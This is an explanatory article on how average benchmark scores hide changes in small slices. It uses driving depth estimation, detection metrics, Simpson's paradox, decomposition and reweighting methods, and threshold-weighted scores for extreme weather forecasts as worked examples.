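# How average benchmark scores hide failures on rare and distant cases

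## Background: benchmarks, error measures and slices

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Most benchmarks summarize each model's results as one average. If some kind of case is rare in the set, a model can get much better or worse at it while the average hardly changes.

Hou and Ohtsuki (2026) give an example of this in *Selection, Not Fusion*. Their model estimates the distance to each point in a camera image from the image and a handful of radar readings. They trained one variant of it twice, once on the usual training data and once after filtering out some faulty distance measurements and adding a term to the training objective. On pixels up to 80 m away, the two models have almost the same average error, 1,318 mm and 1,317 mm. On pixels up to 70 m away, the second model is worse, at 1,227 mm against 1,203 mm. The second model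 must therefore be better between 70 and 80 m, and by a lot, because only 0.7% of the pixels lie there.

The paper gives no separate far error for these two models, so the size of the improvement has to be estimated. Subtracting 0.993 times the 70 m figure from the 80 m figure and dividing by 0.007 gives an error of roughly 17.6 m for the first model and 14.1 m for the second, a drop of about a fifth. These estimates are rough (for the paper's main model, the same calculation gives 13.3 m, while the paper reports 11.4 m), but the second model's far error is clearly lower. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain whether the new training recipe would produce the same improvement again.

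### Test sets, ground truth and leaderboards

The test set is the part of a dataset that developers keep out of training. The model makes a prediction for every case in it, such as a distance for each pixel, a box around a car or a path down the road. Evaluation code then compares the prediction with the ground truth, the measured or labelled answer. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by the result. Organisers often withhold some of the ground truth so that nobody can tune a model to it. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, for example, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) released recordings from three German cities and withheld their maps of a fourth, Stuttgart, for future leaderboards.

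Ground truth for distance has gaps because it usually comes from a laser scanner, which gets no reflection from the sky or from anything beyond its range. Schwarzkopf and colleagues put the typical maximum range at 102 m for nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, and at 75 m for Waymo's perception dataset; their own dataset reaches 409 m. Evaluation code scores only "valid" pixels, those with a usable measurement. A model could therefore make a large error on the distance to a lorry 150 m away without affecting its nuScenes score.

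### Tasks and sensors

Driving systems rely on three main sensors. A camera gives a dense colour picture but doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser light and uses the reflections to locate surfaces as a cloud of 3D points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It is cheap and works well in rain and fog, but it returns far fewer points. In the nuScenes dataset, a radar sweep has 40 to 100 points in the front camera's view, which Hou and Ohtsuki put at three orders of magnitude fewer than lidar.

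Depth estimation means predicting the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The hardest version, monocular depth estimation, uses only one image. This leaves the absolute scale ambiguous, because a scene and a perfect miniature of it produce the same picture (Wu, Nugent and colleagues, 2025, *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*). Other versions add a second camera, radar or sparse lidar.

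In 3D object detection, the model has to find the cars, pedestrians and other objects around the vehicle. It outputs a box for each one, with a position, size and heading, plus a class label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Detectors use lidar, cameras or a combination of sensors.

Motion forecasting models take the recent tracks of other road users, usually with a map, and predict where those users will be over the next few seconds. The models often give several possible paths, each with a probability, because a car at a junction, for example, may turn or go straight.

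Planning means choosing the vehicle's own path, and an "end-to-end" model computes that path directly from sensor data. An easy way to test a planner is to compare its path with the human driver's. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two paths in metres over the predicted period, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of that period. Forecasting uses the same two measures.

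All four tasks get harder with distance, largely because of geometry. An object's width in the image shrinks in proportion to its distance, so its area shrinks with the square of the distance. A car 1.8 m wide, seen by a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, is 180 pixels wide at 20 m. At 200 m it is 18 pixels wide and covers a hundredth of the area. Lidar beams also spread out with distance. With 0.2° between neighbouring beams, the back of the same car, if it is 1.5 m high, returns about 2,200 points at 10 m and about 22 at 100 m. Air and sensor noise degrade the faint signal further.

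How far ahead a vehicle needs to see depends on its speed and how well it brakes. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a dataset for highway trucking, gives the example of a fully loaded truck at 120 km/h, which needs 150 to 200 m to stop. At that speed the truck covers 33 m every second, so seeing 80 m ahead gives about 2.4 seconds of warning, and seeing 100 m ahead gives 3.0. If the truck braked evenly from the instant an obstacle came within 80 m, it would still be going 80 to 95 km/h when it reached the obstacle. Seeing 80 m ahead is plenty for a passenger car in town, but whether the truck can stop depends on the pixels and objects beyond 100 m, where test sets have the least data.

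### Error measures for depth

Let $d_i$ be the true depth at pixel $i$, $\hat d_i$ the predicted depth, and $N$ the number of valid pixels. Four measures cover most of the literature. Mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean squared error (RMSE) are in metres or millimetres:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat d_i - d_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat d_i - d_i)^2}$$

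Absolute relative error (AbsRel) divides each error by the true depth, so that 1 m off at 10 m counts the same as 10 m off at 100 m:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\hat d_i - d_i|}{d_i}$$

The last one, $\delta_1$, is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Higher is better here, whereas for the other three lower is better:

$$\delta_1 = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\Big\{\, i : \max\Big(\frac{\hat d_i}{d_i}, \frac{d_i}{\hat d_i}\Big) < 1.25 \Big\}\Big|$$

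These measures treat far pixels very differently. For example, a test set might contain ten pixels. Nine are at 10 m, and the model predicts 11 m for each. The tenth is at 100 m, and the model predicts 70 m.

| Measure | Score | What the far pixel contributes |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3.9 m | 77% of the total error |
| RMSE | 9.5 m | 99% of the total squared error |
| AbsRel | 0.12 | 25% of the total relative error |
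| $\delta_1$ | 0.90 | the only miss |

RMSE is the most sensitive of the four to a few large errors. *EfficientPENet* (2026) notes that it is the main ranking measure on the depth completion leaderboard of KITTI, an older German driving dataset. On nuScenes, pixels beyond 50 m are 5.1% of the pixels Hou and Ohtsuki score but account for 44.9% of their main model's squared error. This helps explain why, in the opening example, RMSE within 80 m fell by 10%, from 4,471 to 4,012 mm, while MAE did not change.

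A pixel's AbsRel error is at most 1 when the prediction is too near, because depth cannot go below zero, but it has no upper limit when the prediction is too far. *Depth Pro 2* (2026) gives an example from DIODE, a dataset with indoor and outdoor scenes. Around bare branches, the laser ground truth assigns some pixels the depth of the branch although the image shows sky. The model predicts sky, the evaluation sets that to its maximum depth, and these few pixels then account for most of the model's AbsRel on the dataset. Under $\delta_1$, each of them counts as one miss.

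Scores also depend on how predictions are processed before scoring. Because scale is ambiguous in a single image, many papers first rescale and shift the predictions to fit the ground truth as closely as possible. *OpenDepth* (2026) does this in inverse depth before computing AbsRel and $\delta_1$, while *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* (2025) computes both measures without this fitting. Wu and colleagues warn that measures with the same name can differ for this reason, so an AbsRel of 0.10 in one paper may not be comparable with 0.10 in another.

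### Scoring a detector

A detector's boxes never match the labelled boxes perfectly, so a benchmark needs a rule for what counts as a hit. The usual one rests on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total space they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Seen from above, a car is roughly a 4 m by 2 m rectangle. If the detector places a car straight ahead 1 m too far away but gets everything else right, the overlap is 6 m², the union is 10 m², and the IoU is 0.6. That passes a threshold of 0.5 and fails one of 0.7. With a 2 m error, the IoU drops to 0.33 and the box fails both. A 2 m error is small for a car at 150 m and large for one at 10 m, but the same thresholds apply at both distances.

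With the hits settled, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are hits, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false boxes}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{missed objects}}$$

A second box on a car that already has one counts as false.

Both numbers depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. Average precision (AP) gets around this by going through the boxes from most to least confident, tracing precision against recall, and taking the area under the curve. Here is a detector that outputs five boxes on a test set with four cars:

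| Rank | Confidence | Hit? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Recall rises by 0.25 at ranks 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying each rise by the precision at that rank and adding up gives

$$\text{AP} = 0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.69$$

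Most benchmarks smooth the curve first, which makes hardly any difference here. The detector never finds the fourth car, so the last quarter of the curve adds nothing to AP. AP also depends on the order of the boxes. If the same five boxes were ranked with the two false ones last, AP would be 0.75. So a detector's AP can change when its confidences shift, even if it detects the same cars.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the object classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, uses ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. Many driving papers use COCO's scoring rules.

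### Slices, range bins and aggregate scores

An aggregate score is one number computed over the whole test set, such as the 1,318 mm in the opening example. A slice is a part of the test set that shares a stated property, such as pedestrians at night, left turns, or frames recorded in rain. A range bin is a slice defined by an interval of distance from the sensor or vehicle. Papers normally assign cases to range bins by their true distance. If they used the predicted distance, a model's errors could be counted in a different bin.

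Sensible range bins depend on the setting. Ghilotti and colleagues start their farthest depth bin at 250 m, while *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* starts its farthest bin at 10 m in an indoor test. A bin can also contain very little data. The indoor test's farthest bin shows the largest improvement of any bin, with MAE falling from 2.04 to 0.75 m, but it holds only 175 of 29.3 million pixels.

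Some breakdowns by distance use nested ranges instead of separate bins. Papers that combine radar and camera on nuScenes, including Hou and Ohtsuki's, customarily report errors within 50, 70 and 80 m. The 80 m column includes every pixel in the 50 m column, and those pixels make up 95% of its total. The three columns therefore mostly measure the same nearby pixels, which is why the far error in the opening example had to be calculated. This imbalance is not unique to nuScenes. *VistaDepth* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined four common depth datasets, indoor and outdoor, and found that near pixels dominate across them.

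Long before these datasets existed, medical researchers broke down trial results by age, sex or severity of illness, because a treatment can help patients on average and still harm some of them. Vision benchmarks began to report results by object size, with separate COCO scores for small, medium and large objects, and later by class rarity, with separate scores for rare and frequent classes. The term "hidden stratification" comes from work on medical images, including chest X-rays, and describes cases where the group with poor results has no label.

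## How an average hides a change in a small slice

Take a test set and divide it into slices that don't overlap and together cover every case. If the metric is an average over cases, the aggregate score $E$ is a weighted sum of the errors inside the slices:

$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the average error in slice $k$, and $w_k$ is the slice weight. When every pixel counts equally, $w_k$ is the slice's share of the pixels, and the weights add up to 1. MAE, AbsRel and $\delta_1$ are all weighted averages over slices. So is the square of RMSE, though not RMSE itself. AP isn't, because it ranks the boxes from all slices in a single list.

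Two models that run on the same test set share the same weights, so the difference between their aggregates is

$$\Delta E = \sum_k w_k \, \Delta e_k$$

A slice with a weight of 0.04 therefore passes on only 4% of its own change. Suppose 96% of the pixels are near, with an AbsRel of 0.05, and 4% are far, with an AbsRel of 0.15:

$$E = 0.96 \times 0.05 + 0.04 \times 0.15 = 0.0540$$

A new model cuts the error on far pixels by a fifth, to 0.12, and leaves the error on near pixels unchanged. The aggregate error falls by about 2%, to 0.0528. Cutting the near error alone by 2.5% would have given the same aggregate, so nobody can tell from the aggregate which change happened. Eliminating the far error entirely would lower the aggregate only to 0.0480.

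The aggregate can also move in the opposite direction from the small slice. With the same shares of pixels, let the near error be 1.0 m and the far error 10 m. A second model brings the near error down to 0.95 m but lets the far error rise to 11 m:

$$0.96 \times 1.0 + 0.04 \times 10 = 1.360 \text{ m} \qquad\qquad 0.96 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 11 = 1.352 \text{ m}$$

The second model has the better average but is 10% worse on far pixels. There are 24 near pixels for every far one, so a 5 cm improvement on near pixels can hide a loss of up to 1.2 m on far pixels.

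Something similar happened with Hou and Ohtsuki's two models, but with near and far swapped. Pixels within 70 m added about 24 mm to the aggregate error, and pixels between 70 and 80 m reduced it by about 25 mm.

### The averaging rule sets the weights

The weights depend on how the evaluation code averages as well as on how many cases each slice has. Suppose the pixels in the second example come from two images. A city street supplies 9,500 valid pixels, of which 100 are far. An open road supplies 500, because most of the view is sky or out of the lidar's range, and 300 of them are far. Far pixels still make up 4% of the total. But if the code computes an error for each image and then averages the two errors, the far pixels get a weight of 31%, since they are 1% of the valid pixels in one image and 60% in the other.

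| Averaging rule | Weight of far pixels | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel | 4% | 1.36 m | 1.35 m |
| Per image | 31% | 3.75 m | 4.02 m |
| Per range bin | 50% | 5.50 m | 5.98 m |

The predictions are the same in every row. The second model wins narrowly under the first rule and loses under the other two.

Averaging over classes or datasets has similar effects. mAP gives every class the same weight, so in a test set with 10,000 cars and 100 bicycles, one bicycle counts roughly a hundred times as much as one car. Averaging results over a dataset of 500 images and another of 50,000 likewise makes each image in the smaller dataset count a hundred times as much as one in the larger. This can be a sensible way to protect rare cases, but it only protects those with their own class or dataset, which distant cars don't have.

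With RMSE, averaging over images and pooling all pixels can give different winners, even if all images have the same number of pixels. Suppose one model has an RMSE of 1 m on one image and 7 m on another, while its rival has 4.5 m on both. The first model wins by 4.0 m to 4.5 m if the code averages the two images' RMSEs. If the code pools the pixels, the first model's RMSE is $\sqrt{(1^2 + 7^2)/2} = 5.0$ m and it loses. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes such reversals in language processing and points out that they also affect training. Training usually optimizes the average over samples, so even a perfect optimizer can produce a model that does worse on the whole-dataset metric.

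### Mix effects and Simpson's paradox

On a single test set with fixed weights, a model that is better in every slice must also have the better aggregate, because every term in the sum has the same sign. This guarantee disappears when the two scores come from different test sets. Here is an invented example with AbsRel:

| | Near pixels | Near error | Far pixels | Far error | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
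| Model A, city dataset | 95% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Model B, highway dataset | 60% | 0.05 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.094 |

Model B has a smaller error than model A on both near and far pixels, yet its aggregate error is 40% higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here the reversal is a mix effect, because the highway dataset has eight times the share of far pixels, which are harder for both models. If model A kept its two slice errors on the highway dataset, its aggregate error would rise from 0.067 to 0.116. Real driving datasets, such as aiMotive and KITTI, also differ in their mix of distances.

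The best-known real case comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the fall of 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives the overall acceptance rates as 44% for men and 35% for women, which looks like discrimination against women. But women had the higher rate in most of the departments the paper shows. More of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

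A mix effect can also arise on one test set if the models aren't scored on the same cases. For example, a depth model might make no prediction for pixels where its confidence is low. If the evaluation code skips those pixels, that model's average covers an easier mix than the average of a model that predicts every pixel.

### Separating the mix from the errors

When the slice errors and weights are available for both scores, simple arithmetic separates the two causes. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 for comparing rates between populations. Economists know a regression version as the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who used it in 1973 to study wage gaps. With a bar for the average of the A and B values, the difference between two aggregates is

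$$E_B - E_A = \underbrace{\sum_k \bar w_k \,(e_{B,k} - e_{A,k})}_{\text{within slices}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \bar e_k \,(w_{B,k} - w_{A,k})}_{\text{mix}}$$

In the invented example, the average weights are 0.775 for near pixels and 0.225 for far ones, and the average errors are 0.055 and 0.18. This gives

$$\text{within} = 0.775 \times (-0.01) + 0.225 \times (-0.04) = -0.017$$

$$\text{mix} = 0.055 \times (-0.35) + 0.18 \times 0.35 = +0.044$$

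The two parts add up to the observed difference of +0.027. Model B's smaller errors took 0.017 off, and the harder dataset added 0.044.

The exact split depends on the choice of reference. Using the city dataset's weights for the first sum and model B's errors for the second gives −0.012 and +0.039. The opposite choice gives −0.022 and +0.049. Using averages, as above, gives values midway between these. The signs agree in this example, but researchers who report such a split should state which version they used.

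A bigger problem is that the "within" part includes more than the effect of the model. Far pixels on a highway may be farther away, or show smaller objects, than far pixels in a city, and any such difference inside a slice is counted in the "within" part. Narrower slices reduce this problem but leave fewer cases in each. Running both models on both datasets avoids it.

### Reweighting to a target population

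The weighted sum also makes it possible to ask what a model would score on a different mix. Replace the test set's weights with the shares $\pi_k$ that the slices have in the intended use:

$$E^* = \sum_k \pi_k e_k$$

Survey researchers call this post-stratification and use it when, for example, too few young people answer a poll. If 30% of the pixels in the intended use are far, model A's expected AbsRel is $0.7 \times 0.06 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.102$ and model B's is 0.083, so model B now correctly ranks ahead.

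Reweighting assumes that the cases in a slice resemble the cases they stand for. It also amplifies noise. Far pixels make up 5% of the city dataset, so each one has to count six times as much to represent 30% of the target. If the far error of 0.20 is off by 0.02 because it was measured on few pixels, the original aggregate is off by 0.001 and the reweighted one by 0.006.

If a slice is empty, the method fails completely, because there is no $e_k$ to multiply. The lidar in nuScenes falls well short of 150 m, so no weighting of nuScenes results can estimate the error at that distance. Metrics with a fixed range still allow bounds. If a model has a $\delta_1$ of 0.90 on 95% of the target and the other 5% has no test data, its $\delta_1$ on the whole target lies between 0.855 and 0.905. MAE has no upper limit, so the empty slice could raise it by any amount. The remaining options are to collect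 data for the slice, to extrapolate and say so, or to drop the slice from the claim.

### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out a continuous version of this for language-model benchmarks. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 instead of dividing the questions into a few slices. A benchmark then has a distribution of difficulties, as a driving dataset has a distribution of distances, and the benchmark score is the model's average performance over that distribution.

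The paper measures two defects in a benchmark. The first is mismatch, the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match a target distribution. The paper proves that one model's lead over another on the benchmark differs from its lead on the target by at most the mismatch times $L$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. It reports a mismatch of 0.164 for the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. If $L$ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the benchmark would misstate the lead by at most 0.082, so a model that leads by more than that on the target would also lead on the benchmark.

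The second defect is the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring questions, which is a slice with no questions in it. If an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than this gap, it may fall between two questions, and then no number of repeated runs will detect it. An improvement over a wider range must include at least one question, so enough repeated runs will detect it.

To estimate difficulty, Sun and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and models the chance of a correct answer as $\sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They covered 25 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine, and for most of them fitted this formula to the answers of 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. Against a uniform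 target, with questions spread evenly from easy to hard, 10 of the 25 had a mismatch of at least 0.10. Eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Some of these are tiny, such as the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, which has 30 problems and a gap of 0.179. But HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, still has a gap of 0.165.

They also tested whether spreading question difficulty more evenly gives better rankings. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they kept a subset of questions whose difficulty was spread roughly evenly, and compared its ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 for random subsets of the same size. Much of the gain came from Minerva-Math, which rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three benchmarks did not improve.

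These results have some important limits:

- The uniform target is a neutral default for when nothing is known about the use. A high mismatch with it doesn't mean that a benchmark is wrong for a particular purpose.
- Each benchmark's scale runs from its own easiest question to its own hardest. Cases beyond the hardest question are off the scale and never appear as a gap. A depth dataset that stops at 80 m would look complete by this measure.
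- The formula for a correct answer puts an abler model ahead at every difficulty. If it held exactly, reweighting could shrink a lead but never reverse it. The evidence that the mix changes rankings therefore comes from the experiment with the eight mathematics benchmarks, and it is modest.
- The gap estimates are uncertain by 0.017 to 0.041 (one standard deviation), so a benchmark just above the 0.10 line could easily belong below it.

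None of the 25 benchmarks tests driving. Distance is easier to work with than difficulty in one way, because a sensor can measure it without reference to any model.

### Changes that cancel

A stable average can also hide changes that follow no obvious slice. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, studies what he calls projectibility, meaning whether a result on observed cases justifies a particular claim about unobserved ones. One of his arguments is that an average often discards what the next claim needs. His example uses two summaries of the change $\delta_i$ in the score on each question $i$:

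$$\text{net change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{item-level change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

If one question gains 0.20 and another loses 0.20, the net change is zero and the item-level change is 0.20.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight language models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, which makes 32 comparisons. Each model answered every question 20 times as written and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words. Reynolds reports that the median net change in accuracy, ignoring its sign, was 0.0068, while the median item-level change was 0.0678. In a typical comparison, overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while accuracy on the average question changed by almost seven.

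Part of the larger number is noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, its success rates in two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 0.13 on average by chance alone, and taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise from the answers without the added words and subtracted it. The median of their corrected figures is about 0.040, so the item-level change is around six times the net change rather than ten. The effect is still large for some models. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 78.0%, but the tenth of the questions that suffered most showed a corrected drop of about 20 points.

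As Reynolds notes, the 32 comparisons share questions and related models, so they aren't 32 independent confirmations. Each also compares one model under two conditions rather than two different models. The affected questions were mostly different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models' changes was 0.00. No slice defined in advance would have caught the affected questions for all the models. Splitting results by distance or weather reveals changes that vary with those conditions, but other changes can still cancel out within each slice.

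A slice report needs the error of each model as well as the difference between them, because the difference doesn't show failures that both models share equally. Reynolds constructs a case in which ten questions out of a hundred have an expected loss of 0.80 under both the earlier and the later model. Every measure of change is zero, as it would be if neither model had these failures.

### When the aggregate is the right number

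For some decisions, the aggregate error rate is the right measure. Suppose a company wants to know how long its staff will spend correcting a model's labels next month. If every wrong label takes the same time to fix and next month's recordings have the same mix as the test set, the company can estimate the workload directly from the aggregate error rate, which is also less noisy than the error rate of any small slice.

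More generally, let $c_k$ be the harm done by one unit of error in slice $k$. The expected harm from using a model is $\sum_k \pi_k c_k e_k$. The aggregate is guaranteed to rank models by this harm only if its weights $w_k$ are proportional to $\pi_k c_k$. The usual way to meet this condition is to have a test set with the same mix of slices as the intended use, and errors that are equally harmful in every slice.

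In the example with errors in metres, the second model's smaller errors on near pixels lowered the average by 0.048 m, and its larger errors on far pixels raised it by 0.040 m. So even if the test set has the right mix of near and far pixels, the first model is better if a metre of far error matters more than 1.2 times as much as a metre of near error. That seems very likely for a truck that has to brake for something 150 m away. For a parking assistant, the far pixels may not matter at all, in which case the second model is better.

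In some uses, a gain in one slice doesn't make up for a loss in another. Reynolds describes an imaginary law firm that accepts a defect rate of up to 3% in AI-drafted memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. In his hypothetical results, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses has a defect, compared with 18 of 200 on notice periods. If nine in ten requests concerned termination clauses and the rest concerned notice periods, the overall rate would be 1.35%, which is within the limit, but clients asking about notice periods would get a defective memo 9% of the time. The firm therefore has to apply its limit to each type of request separately.

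## Choosing and finding the slices

The law firm in Reynolds's example can tell from a request whether the memo will concern notice periods, so it knows the slice before anyone writes a draft. Many slices in vision benchmarks depend on something nobody knows until later, such as the true distance or the size of the model's error. The variable used to make the split affects what a slice score means and which model scores higher.

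| Split on | Example | What the score measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Recordings made at night | Performance in conditions a user can recognise in advance | The slice may still mix easy and hard cases |
| Ground truth | True distance over 100 m | Performance on things that really are far away | Scored alone, it rewards exaggeration |
| Prediction | Predicted distance over 100 m | How far to trust such a prediction | It leaves out far objects that the model placed nearer |
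| Error | The 5% of cases where a baseline did worst | How bad the failures are | It flatters every other model |

Splitting on inputs is the safest choice because every model gets the same slice and a vehicle can act on the result, for example by driving more slowly at night. But somebody has to record the property that defines the slice. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for metadata that identify the relevant subsets, and driving datasets need them too. A vehicle's log contains the time and place of each recording, but usually not whether the road was wet or the sun was shining into the camera.

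Splitting on predictions is useful in practice because a planner receives only the predicted distance, so it matters how far away an object actually is when the model outputs 150 m. However, two models produce different slices, and a model that never predicts more than 100 m has no cases in the far slice.

### The trap in splitting by ground truth

Suppose a depth model sees three equally common kinds of view. The image suggests a distance of 60, 80 or 100 m, and the true distance is equally likely to be 20 m less than this, exactly this, or 20 m more. The image contains no other clue. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is then the average of the possible distances, called the conditional mean, which is 60, 80 or 100 m. Nobody could do better by that measure with these images. Yet a split by true distance makes the model look biased:

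| True distance | Predictions | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 60 m | +20 m |
| 60 m | 60 and 80 m | +10 m |
| 80 m | 60, 80 and 100 m | 0 |
| 100 m | 80 and 100 m | −10 m |
| 120 m | 100 m | −20 m |

When the true distance is 120 m, the object is always farther away than it appears in the image, so the model always underestimates the distance. If we split the same nine cases by predicted distance instead, the bias is zero in every group.

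A worse model can exploit this. Let a second model add 15 m to every prediction:

| Mean absolute error | Conditional mean | 15 m added |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13.3 m | 18.3 m |
| True distance 100 m or more | 13.3 m | 8.3 m |
| Image suggests 100 m | 13.3 m | 18.3 m |

The second model does better on objects that are truly far away because that slice leaves out the nearer objects whose distance the model overestimated. On objects at 60 m or less, its error is 28.3 m, compared with 13.3 m for the first model. Reporting only the farthest range bin would therefore hide a problem that is visible when all the bins are reported.

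In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) describe the general problem that if people judge forecasters only after a disaster, always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution in which a third of the variance was predictable. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each perfect forecast. Over all outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

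The problem is worse when outcomes are harder to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the perfect forecast scored best on the extreme outcomes too. If a depth model is accurate to a few centimetres at 10 m, exaggerating depth there would improve its score very little. At 150 m, depth estimated from the image may be uncertain by tens of metres, so the problem affects the farthest range bins most.

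### Scoring the extremes fairly

One remedy is to show both splits. Detection benchmarks already do something like this, because they measure recall over the real objects and precision over the model's boxes. A depth paper could keep its usual table and add one binned by predicted distance. When comparing two models, it could bin by the average of their predictions so that both have the same bins.

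Another remedy is a threshold-weighted score, which covers every case but counts only the part of the error beyond a threshold. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops such scores for single-number predictions. In the version based on squared error, with prediction $x$, true value $y$ and threshold $t$, the penalties are:

| Case | Penalty |
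|---|---|
| Both values are beyond the threshold | $(x-y)^2$ |
| Miss: only the true value is beyond it | $(y-t)^2$ |
| False alarm: only the prediction is beyond it | $(x-t)^2 + 2(x-t)(t-y)$ |
| Neither value is beyond it | 0 |

With a threshold of 90 m in the depth example, the conditional mean scores 89 m² and the model that adds 15 m scores 206 m², so the better model again has the lower score. Most of the second model's penalty comes from false alarms.

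For forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, the usual tool is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_t^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 \, dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome $y$ will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This score is proper, so forecasters get the best expected result by stating their true beliefs. With the threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, Lerch and colleagues' perfect forecast gets 0.018 and the extremist gets 0.575.

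### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In weather forecasting, the choice of cases affects whether AI or physics-based models look better at predicting extremes. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. It selects cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place broke that place's 1979–2017 record for the month, including 162,751 heat records. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, record-breaking or not, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

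The AI models also underpredicted more when a record fell by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' predictions have an implicit cap near the most extreme values in their training data. But the depth example shows the same pattern without a cap, since the bias goes from 0 at 80 m to −20 m at 120 m. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that any ideal forecast of the mean shows this pattern. For a given forecast, raising the threshold removes the lowest outcomes from the slice, so the average of the remaining outcomes rises or stays the same while the forecast does not change. Deterministic AI models usually learn to predict something close to the mean. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as real weather.

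Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and tried to rule it out. They compared HRES with a version of the AI model GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and also compared their precision and recall. HRES did better on both checks.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, then applied several scores to one set of forecasts for 2022. The lead author of the disputed study is one of the co-authors. For heat records, the models made very different kinds of mistakes:

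| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES generally had the smallest squared error on the observed records. On the threshold-weighted squared error, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was usually best. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted penalty for heat, and a score computed only on observed records doesn't count them.

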